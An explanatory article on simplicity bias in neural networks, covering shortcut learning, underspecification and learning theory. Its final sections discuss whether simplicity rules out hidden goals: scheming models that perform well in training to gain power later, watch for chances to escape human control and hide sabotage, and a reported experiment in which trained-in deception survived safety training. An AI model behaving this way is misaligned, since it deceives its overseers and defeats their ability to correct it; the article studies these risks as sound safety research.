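# Simplicity bias in neural networks: whether learning heuristics instead of the target helps or hurts AI safety

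## What simplicity bias is and what the dispute is about

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn a simple rule when more complicated rules would also fit the training data. Neural networks are the programs behind modern image classifiers, game-playing agents and chatbots. Developers supply examples and a training procedure rather than writing the rules themselves, and find out afterwards, partly by testing, what rule the network learned. Many machine-learning researchers think simplicity bias is a main reason networks perform so well on inputs that were not in their training data. AI safety researchers disagree about whether it makes AI safer. Some find it reassuring because a simple rule should have no room for a hidden goal. Others answer that a simplified version of what people want can do harm without any hidden goal.

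### How training leaves the rule open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Training requires a collection of examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on those examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly calculating whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower it, then shifting all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The target is the behaviour that the developers intend the finished network to have. It affects training only through the examples, and more than one rule usually fits them.

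The Waterbirds dataset shows the problem on a small scale. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The network has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The waterbirds include gulls, pelicans and mallards, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. A network can therefore lower its loss by learning what waterbirds look like, which is the target, or by learning to tell water from trees. Telling water from trees gets 95% of the training pictures right with no knowledge of birds, and a large network can memorise the exceptions.

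Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on 4,795 of these pictures, only 56 of which showed a waterbird on land. The network labelled every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. It probably used both the bird and the background, because a network that relied only on the bird should do about equally well on any background, and one that relied only on the background should get nearly all the mismatched birds wrong.

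Such looseness is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that developers kept aside). They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. The retrained copies scored about the same on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests.

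D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the data and the goal. In one case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked. If so, the classifier had to use it to get the best possible score on that data. Waterbirds is closer to underspecification, because the bird alone determines the label.

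Even in a tiny problem, an enormous number of rules can fit the training data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on rules that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, and after a network has seen 64 of them, about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules still match every training example. A learner that picks among those rules at random does no better than chance on the unseen half. The networks did much better than chance when the target was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Simplicity bias is the inductive bias of neural networks towards simpler rules.

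### What counts as simple

That definition depends on what "simpler" means. Researchers use at least five measures of simplicity, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that a broadly applicable one "remains elusive".

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, or a rule together with the data it fails to predict. The ideal version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the rule. No procedure can compute that length in general, so researchers use stand-ins. Mingard and colleagues list the rule's outputs as a string of bits and measure how well it compresses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length from how many examples a network needs to learn the rule. By this measure, the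 background is the simpler feature if a network can learn it from fewer photographs.

A rule's share of parameter space is the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives the intuition that the more conditions it takes to specify a rule, the smaller the volume of parameter settings that produces it. The local learning coefficient applies a related idea to a particular solution, measuring its complexity from the shape of the loss around it. If the parameters can change a lot with little rise in the loss, the solution lies in a broad basin and has a low coefficient, which means it is simpler.

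Frequency and sensitivity both describe how abruptly a rule's output changes as its input changes. The output of a low-frequency rule changes slowly. For inputs made of bits, the usual measure is average sensitivity, which *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) defines as the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes the output, averaged over all inputs of a given length.

Some researchers define simple patterns as the ones a network learns first. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of small language models that learned which pairs of words or word fragments go together, then longer sequences, and only later how nested brackets match. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early on Waterbirds, average accuracy on new pictures was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 6.7%.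 This is roughly what one would expect if the network had learned the background before the bird.

Speed of computation is measured by the number of steps between input and output, and it can conflict with short description length. For example, a program that computes the digits of pi is shorter than a printed table of them, but it takes longer to give the millionth digit. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the preference for fast programs as the speed prior. Speed also comes up in arguments about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for a goal the developers did not intend. A scheming system would have to spend some computation on the pretence, which would make it slower.

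### Two measures, two rankings

There are about a million strings of 20 bits, and different rules can label each one yes or no. One rule, parity, labels a string yes when it has an odd number of ones. Another, which we can call the guest list, labels 100 randomly chosen strings yes and the rest no.

| | Parity | Guest list |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | one sentence, for strings of any length | 2,000 bits written out, nearly 1,500 in the most compact code |
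| Average sensitivity | 20, the maximum | below 0.004 |

Parity is far simpler than the guest list by description length. But it is as complex as a rule can be by average sensitivity, because flipping any bit of any string changes the output. The guest list is much simpler by that measure, since its output is "no" for almost every string and flipping a bit rarely changes it.

In practice, what networks learn follows sensitivity more closely here, at least for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that a transformer that fits such a sensitive rule must be at a very steep minimum, where slight changes to the parameters ruin the fit. The steepness drops sharply if the transformer can write out intermediate steps, according to *Lower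 Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025).

The type of network also matters. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) randomly set the parameters of an LSTM, an older design, and examined the rules it computed on five-bit strings. Parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, came up over 60,000 times more often than it would if rules were drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones. Random transformers favored low-sensitivity rules, whose output rarely changes when one bit is flipped, much more strongly than random LSTMs did.

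Even a proven bias may not decide the outcome of training. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that certain functions take up a zero share of a transformer's parameter space once inputs are long enough. One of them is FIRST, which just outputs the first bit of its input. Transformers still learned FIRST on inputs of practical length.

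Simplicity is also hard to measure in large networks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) took CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and smoothed the response of its internal units, which should make the network simpler. In one version of CLIP, an existing sensitivity measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while their own measure, which compares the network's sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Anyone who argues that networks will not learn a dangerous rule because they favour simple ones therefore has to use one measure of simplicity throughout, and training has to actually favour rules that are simple by that measure.

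### Approximations and shortcuts

A network can fail to learn its target in two ways that look alike in training. It can learn an approximation, which is a coarser version of the target that errs mainly on rare or fine cases, or a shortcut, which is a different rule that agrees with the target on most training data but departs from it elsewhere. For example, a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds has learned an approximation if it judges by bills and feet but misclassifies a few unusual species, and a shortcut if it looks for water. Both can consist of heuristics, which are cues or rules of thumb that predict the right output without carrying out the full intended rule, so finding heuristics inside a network is not enough to show which of the two it has learned.

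Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, give a forecasting example of approximation. They fed a forecasting model a signal combining a slow wave with a fast one. The version that reads the series in blocks of 16 points did badly on the fast wave and much better on the slow one, so its output was a smoother version of the correct forecast.

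*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location. People use shape, but the network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended cue, and testing on held-out pictures from the same source could not have exposed the error.

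Approximations and shortcuts therefore carry different risks. An approximation tends to fail on unusual inputs and close calls, where its developers might think to look, and training on more examples of those cases usually helps. These failures can still be dangerous, since the rare case can be the one with the most at stake. A shortcut can fail on ordinary inputs after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. For example, if the classifier that relies on backgrounds is used with a camera in a wood, with a duck pond just out of frame, it will label every duck a landbird, although nothing about the ducks is unusual. The counterpart in systems that act is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

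Real networks often fall somewhere between the two. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved gradually from one feature to another as the training data grew, and used both for a while.

### The claims in dispute

The disagreement over safety comes down to three claims, which people often run together:

1. Training yields simplifications of the target.
2. Simple solutions lack extra dangerous structure, such as a hidden goal.
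3. The simplification itself can cause unintended harm.

Some experiments directly support the empirical claim that training yields simplifications. In the seven-input experiments of Mingard and colleagues, networks with a strong simplicity bias most often settled on a rule simpler than the target. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs generally fail to learn the target function, because the best rule for noisy data is often less sensitive than the target and the transformers' bias also favors less sensitive rules. But training does not always yield a simplification. Marty and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits that carried faint identifying marks. With enough data, the networks stopped relying on the digit's shape and used the marks instead, which were harder to learn but predicted the label better.

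Someone might accept that training yields simplifications and argue that this makes scheming less likely. On this view, a scheming network needs everything a well-behaved one needs, plus a goal of its own and some way of judging when to hide it. A bias towards simplicity would tend to leave those extra parts out. People who hold this view can still expect AI systems to make plenty of mistakes, but they don't expect them to scheme.

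Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training may simplify the behaviour developers intend, and that this could be harmful. Even if developers described the behaviour they want in thousands of pages, and the training data made exactly that behaviour the best solution, training on a finite amount of data might still produce "a simplification of our intent". Human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, so a heuristic that complies with them on most training inputs may be much simpler than the values. They present the mathematics behind this as a proof of concept and do not claim to have observed the effect in a deployed system.

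The two positions are compatible, because a network could have no hidden goal and still do damage by following a crude version of its instructions. Someone could also accept that training favors simple solutions but deny that this keeps hidden goals out, because a short selfish goal may be simpler than a long list of human values.

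## When a simpler rule beats the intended one: the mathematics

The claim that training yields simplifications of the target is easier to put into equations than the claims about hidden goals and harm. The equations come from different branches of statistics, but each has one penalty for a rule's complexity and another for its errors. The error penalty grows in proportion to the number of training examples, while the complexity penalty grows much more slowly or stays fixed. A simple rule that is slightly wrong can therefore beat the intended rule when data are scarce and lose to it as more are added. The amount of data needed for the intended rule to win depends on how much more complex it is and how often the two rules disagree.

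### What random parameters produce

The parameter-function map links each setting of a network's parameters to the rule the network computes with that setting. Many settings give the same rule, and some rules appear far more often than others when the parameters are set at random.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the rules that turn up often are simple. They borrow a bound from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with description length:

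P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the rule f, and K(f) is an estimate of the rule's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the rule. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a rule's probability, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand.

The bound requires that the map have a short description compared with the rules it produces, and that many parameter settings lead to the same rule. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet both conditions. Even then, the bound only fixes the form of any bias a network has, and does not prove that a given network has one. It is also only an upper limit on how common a rule can be, so it keeps complex rules from being common but allows simple rules to be rare. The bound is therefore compatible with the proof that FIRST,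 a very simple rule, takes up a vanishing share of a transformer's parameter space.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested for this bias in real networks. They took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, set its parameters at random up to ten billion times, and counted how often each rule appeared. All the common rules had low complexity. A curve fitted to the counts suggests that the most and least likely rules differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion samples can cover only about ten orders. They also studied how a larger image network with random parameters labels 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The more probable labelings were again simpler, as measured by how densely the network's decision boundaries are packed.

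Complex rules far outnumber simple ones, which counteracts a bias towards simplicity. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their seven-input study, found that each rule's probability falls as about 2^(−K). The two effects roughly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple rule as a complex one. With a slightly weaker bias, where each rule's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), rules of a given complexity would together be about a thousand times as likely as rules 100 bits simpler.

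Mingard and colleagues then deliberately weakened the bias, which earlier studies had not been able to do. In networks whose units use a particular S-shaped response, the bias weakens as the spread of the random starting parameters increases. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but this no longer offset the greater number of complex rules. After training on half of the 128 possible inputs, these networks usually settled on rules more complex than the target, and when the target was simple they did much worse on the other half. Widening the spread also raised the error on photographs and handwritten digits. This is better evidence than a correlation that simplicity bias explains the networks' good performance, although a wider spread could also affect training in other ways.

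The same calculation shows how a simplification can win. To predict what a trained network will compute, Mingard and colleagues multiply a rule's probability under random parameters by its chance of getting every training example right. If the rule is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, that chance is (1 − ε)^m for m examples:

probability after training ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose that a simplified rule is ten bits shorter than the target and wrong on 5% of inputs. If probability falls as 2^(−K), the simplified rule starts out 1,024 times as likely as the target. It has about a 3.8% chance of getting all of 64 random examples right, so after 64 examples it is still about 38 times as likely, averaged over possible training sets. The two rules become equally likely at about 135 examples, or at about 690 if the simplified rule is wrong on only 1% of inputs. In the seven-input problem, a version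 of this formula that groups rules by complexity predicted the main patterns in what trained networks learned. Mingard and colleagues could not run the full calculation on the image networks because they were too big.

Developers benefit from this bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues combine it with the PAC-Bayes theorem, which gives an upper limit on how often a learner should be wrong on new inputs. The more likely random parameters are to reproduce the training labels, the lower the limit. They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to sort them into two groups. Its error on new digits was 2.3%, against a limit of 13.4%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 32.0% and 48.5%. When they corrupted more of the training labels, the error and the limit rose together. But the theorem only covers new inputs from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works on that source can stay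 within the limit and still fail after a distribution shift.

Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target before the fast ones, is a separate reason to expect simplifications. In the mathematical limit of very wide networks, the remaining error splits into separate patterns, and gradient descent shrinks each at its own rate, usually faster for smoother patterns. If the error on a slow wave shrinks 100 times as fast as the error on a fast wave, more than 95% of the fast wave's error remains when 99% of the slow wave's error has gone. A network that stops training early would then have learned an approximation of its target that lacks the fine detail. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Canatar and colleagues on such wide networks, which found that functions lined up with the dominant patterns in the data are learned faster and generalise better.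 Networks of ordinary width can change these rates as they learn, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide to them.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

The formula for surviving training examples assumes that a rule is either right or wrong on each one. But most networks output probabilities, which can be slightly better or worse on every example. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a more general result from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings can compute the same function.

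The result concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with some weight on every parameter setting and reweights each one by how well it predicts the data. After n examples, the learner has multiplied the weight of a setting with average loss ℓ by e^(−nℓ). The resulting distribution of weight is the posterior. We want to know which of two regions of parameter space holds more of the posterior, the one around a simple but less accurate solution u or the one around an accurate but more complex solution v.

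A region's weight depends on how low its loss gets and how broad it is near the minimum. The lowest point contributes the factor e^(−nℓ(u)). Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much of their weight, and their volume shrinks roughly as n^(−λ(u)) as n grows, where λ(u) is the local learning coefficient. With a single parameter w and a loss of w², these settings span a width proportional to n^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, so the width shrinks only as n^(−1/4) and λ is 1/4. Flatter solutions lose volume more slowly, which is why a low coefficient counts as simple.

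Multiplying the two factors and taking the logarithm gives −nℓ(u) − λ(u) log n for the region around u, and the same expression with v for the other region. Subtracting one from the other gives the log-odds:

log-odds of u over v = [ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] × n + [λ(v) − λ(u)] × log n

The first bracket is negative because v has the lower loss, and the second is positive because v is more complex. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that Bayesian comparison penalises complexity automatically, even when the models start with equal prior probability.

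To see how long the simple solution can remain more probable, suppose its loss is higher by 0.001 and its learning coefficient is lower by 20. This loss gap could come from a situation that occurs once in a thousand examples and adds one unit to the simple solution's loss each time. The log-odds in favor of the simple solution are then −0.001n + 20 log n, using natural logarithms.

| Training examples | Log-odds | Which solution the posterior favours |
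|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 178 | simple, by about 10⁷⁷ to 1 |
| 240,000 | 7.8 | simple, by about 2,400 to 1 |
| 248,500 | 0 | neither |
| 260,000 | −10.6 | accurate, by about 41,000 to 1 |

The simple solution wins until about 250,000 examples, and the switch is abrupt. If the situation were ten times rarer, making the loss gap 0.0001, the switch would come at about 3 million examples. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n. If those terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the switch in the table would move by about 11,000 examples. They therefore matter little here, but they could decide the outcome when data are very scarce.

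In the safety argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, v is exactly the behaviour the developers want. The posterior can still favour u below the crossing point, but favours v above it.

The situation is worse if the simple solution fits the training distribution as well as the target does. The first bracket is then zero, and the log-odds equal the gap in learning coefficients times log n. More data of the same kind increases the posterior odds of the simple solution, so the posterior never switches to the target. The network that sorted stars from moons by their position had this kind of problem, and only different pictures could have corrected it.

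### A case in which the simple solution was the general one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to one experiment as a sign that the trade-off occurs in real training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers sequences of 16 pairs. Each pair consisted of eight numbers and a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The weights stayed the same within a sequence, so the transformer could infer them from earlier pairs and use them to predict the next sum. The researchers drew the weights for each training sequence from a fixed pool, and varied its size from 1 set of weights to 32,768. They also trained a transformer on new weights for every sequence.

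A transformer can do this task by memorising the pool and working out which set of weights the current sequence uses. It can instead use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the pairs alone and so also works for weights outside the pool. For any finite pool, memorising gives the lowest loss on the training distribution. As the pool grows, memorising has less of an advantage over ridge regression and should require a more complex solution.

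As the formula predicts, transformers trained with pools of 16 to 128 first moved towards ridge regression, and their loss on new weights fell. They then switched to memorising, and that loss rose again. Transformers with very small pools went more or less straight to memorising. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the learning coefficients of the fully trained networks by measuring how much the loss rose at nearby parameter settings. For small pools, the memorising networks had lower coefficients than the networks that had settled on ridge regression. The memorising networks' coefficients rose with pool size, and overtook those of the ridge regression networks at around the size where transformers began to approach ridge regression before memorising.

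The experiment supports the idea of a trade-off between loss and complexity, but it gives no reason to think that simple solutions are usually the bad ones. In the argument about safety, u is a crude version of what developers want. In the experiment, u was the general method, and further training replaced it with a solution that fitted the training distribution better but worked worse elsewhere. A developer who wanted a transformer that could handle new weights would have been better off with u.

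The formula also failed for large pools. It implies that memorising should always win eventually, however big the pool, but with pools of 362 or more, the transformers settled on ridge regression and never left it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been too small to memorise that much, that they may have needed more training or lost some of their ability to change, or that gradient descent may really differ from Bayesian inference here. Their tests did not settle the question. The coefficients of the memorising networks also unexpectedly stopped rising once the pool passed 32, perhaps because those networks had only partly learned the memorising solution.

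### Counting the bits

Marty and colleagues reach a similar trade-off by way of data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of pictures that they already have. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever corrections the rule needs. This is a two-part code. A good rule saves on corrections but may take many bits to write down. For N examples, the cost that matters in comparing rules is

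bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example

The excess bits are how many more bits per label the rule needs than the best possible predictor. An ideal compressor picks the rule with the lowest total, and Marty and colleagues propose that neural networks behave roughly like one.

They apply the idea to data from several environments, such as photographs from different places, and compare a shortcut with two other kinds of rule. A robust rule relies on features that mean the same thing everywhere, like the shape of the bird. An environment-dependent rule identifies where each picture was taken and uses whatever patterns hold there. It predicts best on the training data but can fail in a new place.

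Suppose that the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.05 excess bits per example, the robust rule takes 600 bits and costs 0.01, and the environment-dependent rule takes 5,600 bits and costs nothing extra. The totals are then:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 610 | 5,600 |
| 12,500 | 725 | 725 | 5,600 |
| 100,000 | 5,100 | 1,600 | 5,600 |
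| 500,000 | 25,100 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,100 | 10,600 | 5,600 |

Simplicity bias favors the shortcut up to 12,500 examples, the robust rule between 12,500 and 500,000, and the environment-dependent rule beyond that. Marty and colleagues call the middle range the robustness window. A stronger simplicity bias does harm at the start of the window, because it delays the move from the shortcut to the robust rule, but helps at the end by delaying the move away from the robust rule. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes make a model more robust.

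The window may not exist. If the robust rule in the example took more than 4,500 bits to describe, the ideal compressor would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment-dependent rule at 110,000 examples. This problem is more likely when the target needs a very long description, as many alignment researchers believe human values do.

The first switch depends on the number of examples on which the two rules disagree. The robust rule takes 500 more bits to describe than the shortcut, so it needs to save 500 bits on labels. If the shortcut needs one more bit than the robust rule to encode the label for each disagreement, 500 disagreements are enough, whether they are spread over 12,500 examples or make up the whole dataset. Examples on which both rules give the same answer with the same confidence make no difference. Developers who know which shortcut to worry about can therefore collect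 examples that contradict it, but this is not much help against a shortcut nobody has thought of.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on data in which they controlled how complex and how predictive each feature was. They trained small networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit was at least five. They coloured each digit red or green and sometimes added a watermark, a column of black and white pixels at the right edge. Each picture belonged to one of two environments. In one, high digits were red and low digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed.

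In the first setup, three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time. The shape of the digit always gave the right label but was harder to learn. As the theory predicted, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more.

In the second setup, networks eventually switched from using shape to using the watermarks. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone didn't predict the label, and Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels so that shape alone could predict at most 85% of them correctly. The watermark showed which environment a picture came from, and therefore how to interpret its colour, so a network that used watermark and colour together could get every label right. But each environment had 50 watermark patterns, which the network had to memorise, so the switch took a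 lot of data.

To predict when each switch would happen, Marty and colleagues measured the description length of each rule using prequential coding. They trained a network on a few examples, measured how badly it predicted the next batch, added that batch to the training data, and started again with a fresh network. The description length is the total extra loss before the network has finished learning. To measure one feature at a time, they shuffled the others so that those features no longer predicted the label.

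They repeated the comparison while varying the noise in the labels and colours and the number of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in value. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when the colours were noisier. They stopped relying on shape sooner when the labels were noisier, and later when there were more watermark patterns.

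This is strong evidence for the theory in this setting, but the prediction and the outcome are not fully independent. Marty and colleagues measured a rule's description length by how quickly a network learns it alone, then predicted when a network would learn it in competition with another rule. Some relationship between the two was likely, but the experiment also showed that a simple sum of description length and prediction cost gives the switching point fairly accurately. The test was limited to small networks with two hidden layers and to features that were easy to separate. They expect that networks facing many partly predictive features may blend them, which their theory does not yet cover.

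### Where the mathematics may not apply

The log-odds formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them and can get stuck or stop before it reaches the solution with the highest posterior probability.

Some evidence suggests that the difference is small. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often a standard form of gradient descent finds a given rule with the rule's probability in the Bayesian posterior. The two matched well, to a first approximation, across several types of network and dataset. The study concludes that gradient descent is not the main source of the networks' bias towards simple rules. The Boolean experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues support this conclusion, although the researchers had to use two variants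 of gradient descent because the plain version did not fit the training data perfectly.

The theoretical case for treating gradient descent as equivalent to Bayesian sampling is weaker. Gradient descent's steps are noisy because it usually works from small random batches of examples. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this noise would make gradient descent sample from the Bayesian posterior if the noise had the right strength, was equal in every direction, and stayed the same throughout parameter space. There is no general reason to expect a real network to meet those conditions. Mingard and colleagues think that biases from the training procedure, beyond the simplicity bias of random parameters, probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4. If so, results about random parameters leave out something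 important about the models that safety researchers worry about most.

Some networks also become simpler during training, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds a simpler rule that works on new ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their account, in which complexity rises over training, does not explain this, but they say the terms the formula leaves out might.

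Another problem is that a rule's description length depends on the language used to write it. The Waterbirds target is very short in a language with a single word for "waterbird", and long in a language that only has words for colours and textures. Using Kolmogorov complexity partly solves this, because the lengths of the shortest programs for a rule in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. The constant is the same for every rule, so it hardly matters when the rules differ by millions of bits. But in the worked example the shortcut and the robust rule differ by only 500 bits. A translator could easily be longer than that, so the shortcut could be simpler in one reasonable language and the robust rule simpler in another.

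Researchers deal with this either by trying several measures or by defining simplicity relative to the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues say there is "nothing fundamental" about their compression-based measure, and they got similar results with the length of the shortest logical formula and with two measures of sensitivity. The measures still differed in which regularities they could detect. Marty and colleagues take the second approach, using description lengths that depend on the network doing the learning. The learning coefficient does not require a programming language, but it depends on the type of network and on the data. It is therefore risky to judge a rule's simplicity without testing it on a network, because a short English description is weak evidence that the rule is simple for a network.

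Pretraining also changes the language in which rules are described. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. The model starts fine-tuning with many concepts already learned, and a rule that uses those concepts needs few additional bits. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on diverse data could in this way let models learn robust rules from less data. In the worked example, if pretraining cut the robust rule from 600 bits to 150, that rule would overtake the shortcut at 1,250 examples instead of 12,500.

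But pretraining could shorten other rules too. If it also cut the environment-dependent rule from 5,600 bits to 650, the robust rule would lose its lead at 50,000 examples instead of 500,000. Whether pretraining helps therefore depends on which concepts the model learned and which rules they shorten. Measuring this in a large model would take a great deal of compute, because prequential coding requires training a new network for every point on the learning curve. Marty and colleagues give this as their reason for using small networks and toy data.

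## Arguments about whether simplicity rules out hidden goals

A model that schemes can give the same answers in training as a model that just does what its developers want. Which model results then depends on training's inductive bias, and more data of the same kind will only favor the simpler one. Much of the debate is therefore about which model is simpler, and it rests mostly on argument because nobody has measured this.

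### Why training might remove a hidden goal

The hope is that a bias towards simplicity would leave out the extra reasoning a schemer needs, since that reasoning doesn't make the model better at its task. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether training will produce schemers, describes what this reasoning involves. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It also has to keep checking whether it can escape human control yet, while people may be trying to fool it with staged opportunities. If it sabotages its developers' work meanwhile, it also has to hide the sabotage.

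Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe how training might remove a hidden agent from a network that learns to imitate people. To pass as human, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time. Replacing the agent with a constant "yes" would leave the output unchanged and make the network simpler, so any common form of simplicity bias should favour the replacement. Even without such a bias, they argue, gradient descent would tend to convert the agent's parameters to a more useful task, such as spotting exceptions to the usual human behaviour.

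The agent could not easily protect itself. It can only approve the human-like output or not, and withholding approval would lower the network's accuracy and lead gradient descent to change the agent. With only one viable choice, it cannot steer the changes to its own parameters. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive because it depends on the network's design. For example, the same parameters might serve both the agent and the imitation. They expect such parameters to drift towards the job that training rewards, much as a network that can recognise both pictures and music would get worse at music if its training continued with only pictures.

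This is the strongest form of the hope, but it assumes that the network's skill doesn't depend on the agent. If the network is good at its task because of the agent's planning, removing the agent would also remove the skill.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the modern case for worrying about scheming, points to experimental evidence against the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. His team trained language models to deceive and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but survived in large ones. Hubinger first said that this disproved the idea. A critic objected that the team had trained the deception in directly. Deception that a model worked out for itself, as a means to another goal, might be easier or harder to remove. Hubinger then agreed that "disprove" was too strong.

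### Counting possible schemers

One of the main arguments for expecting schemers is that many different goals could produce one. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power later, then an AI has a reason to do well whether it wants to make paperclips or prove theorems. A model that isn't scheming will do well only if its goal is close to what training rewards. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well, so other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer. Carlsmith sets out this argument but prefers a looser version, in which we should take the possibility of a schemer seriously because there are many ways to end up with one, at least until we learn more about what training favours.

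In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one. But networks usually generalise well enough to be useful, so this way of reasoning must be flawed.

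Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of those assignments are correct on all 992 problems the network trained on. The share of these that are also correct on at least half of the other problems is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. A learner that picked one of these at random would almost certainly fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

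A network can generalise well even when bad solutions are available. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training set but do badly on new examples. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training started from the same place and passed close to many of these bad solutions, but ended at one that scored 98.5% on the test.

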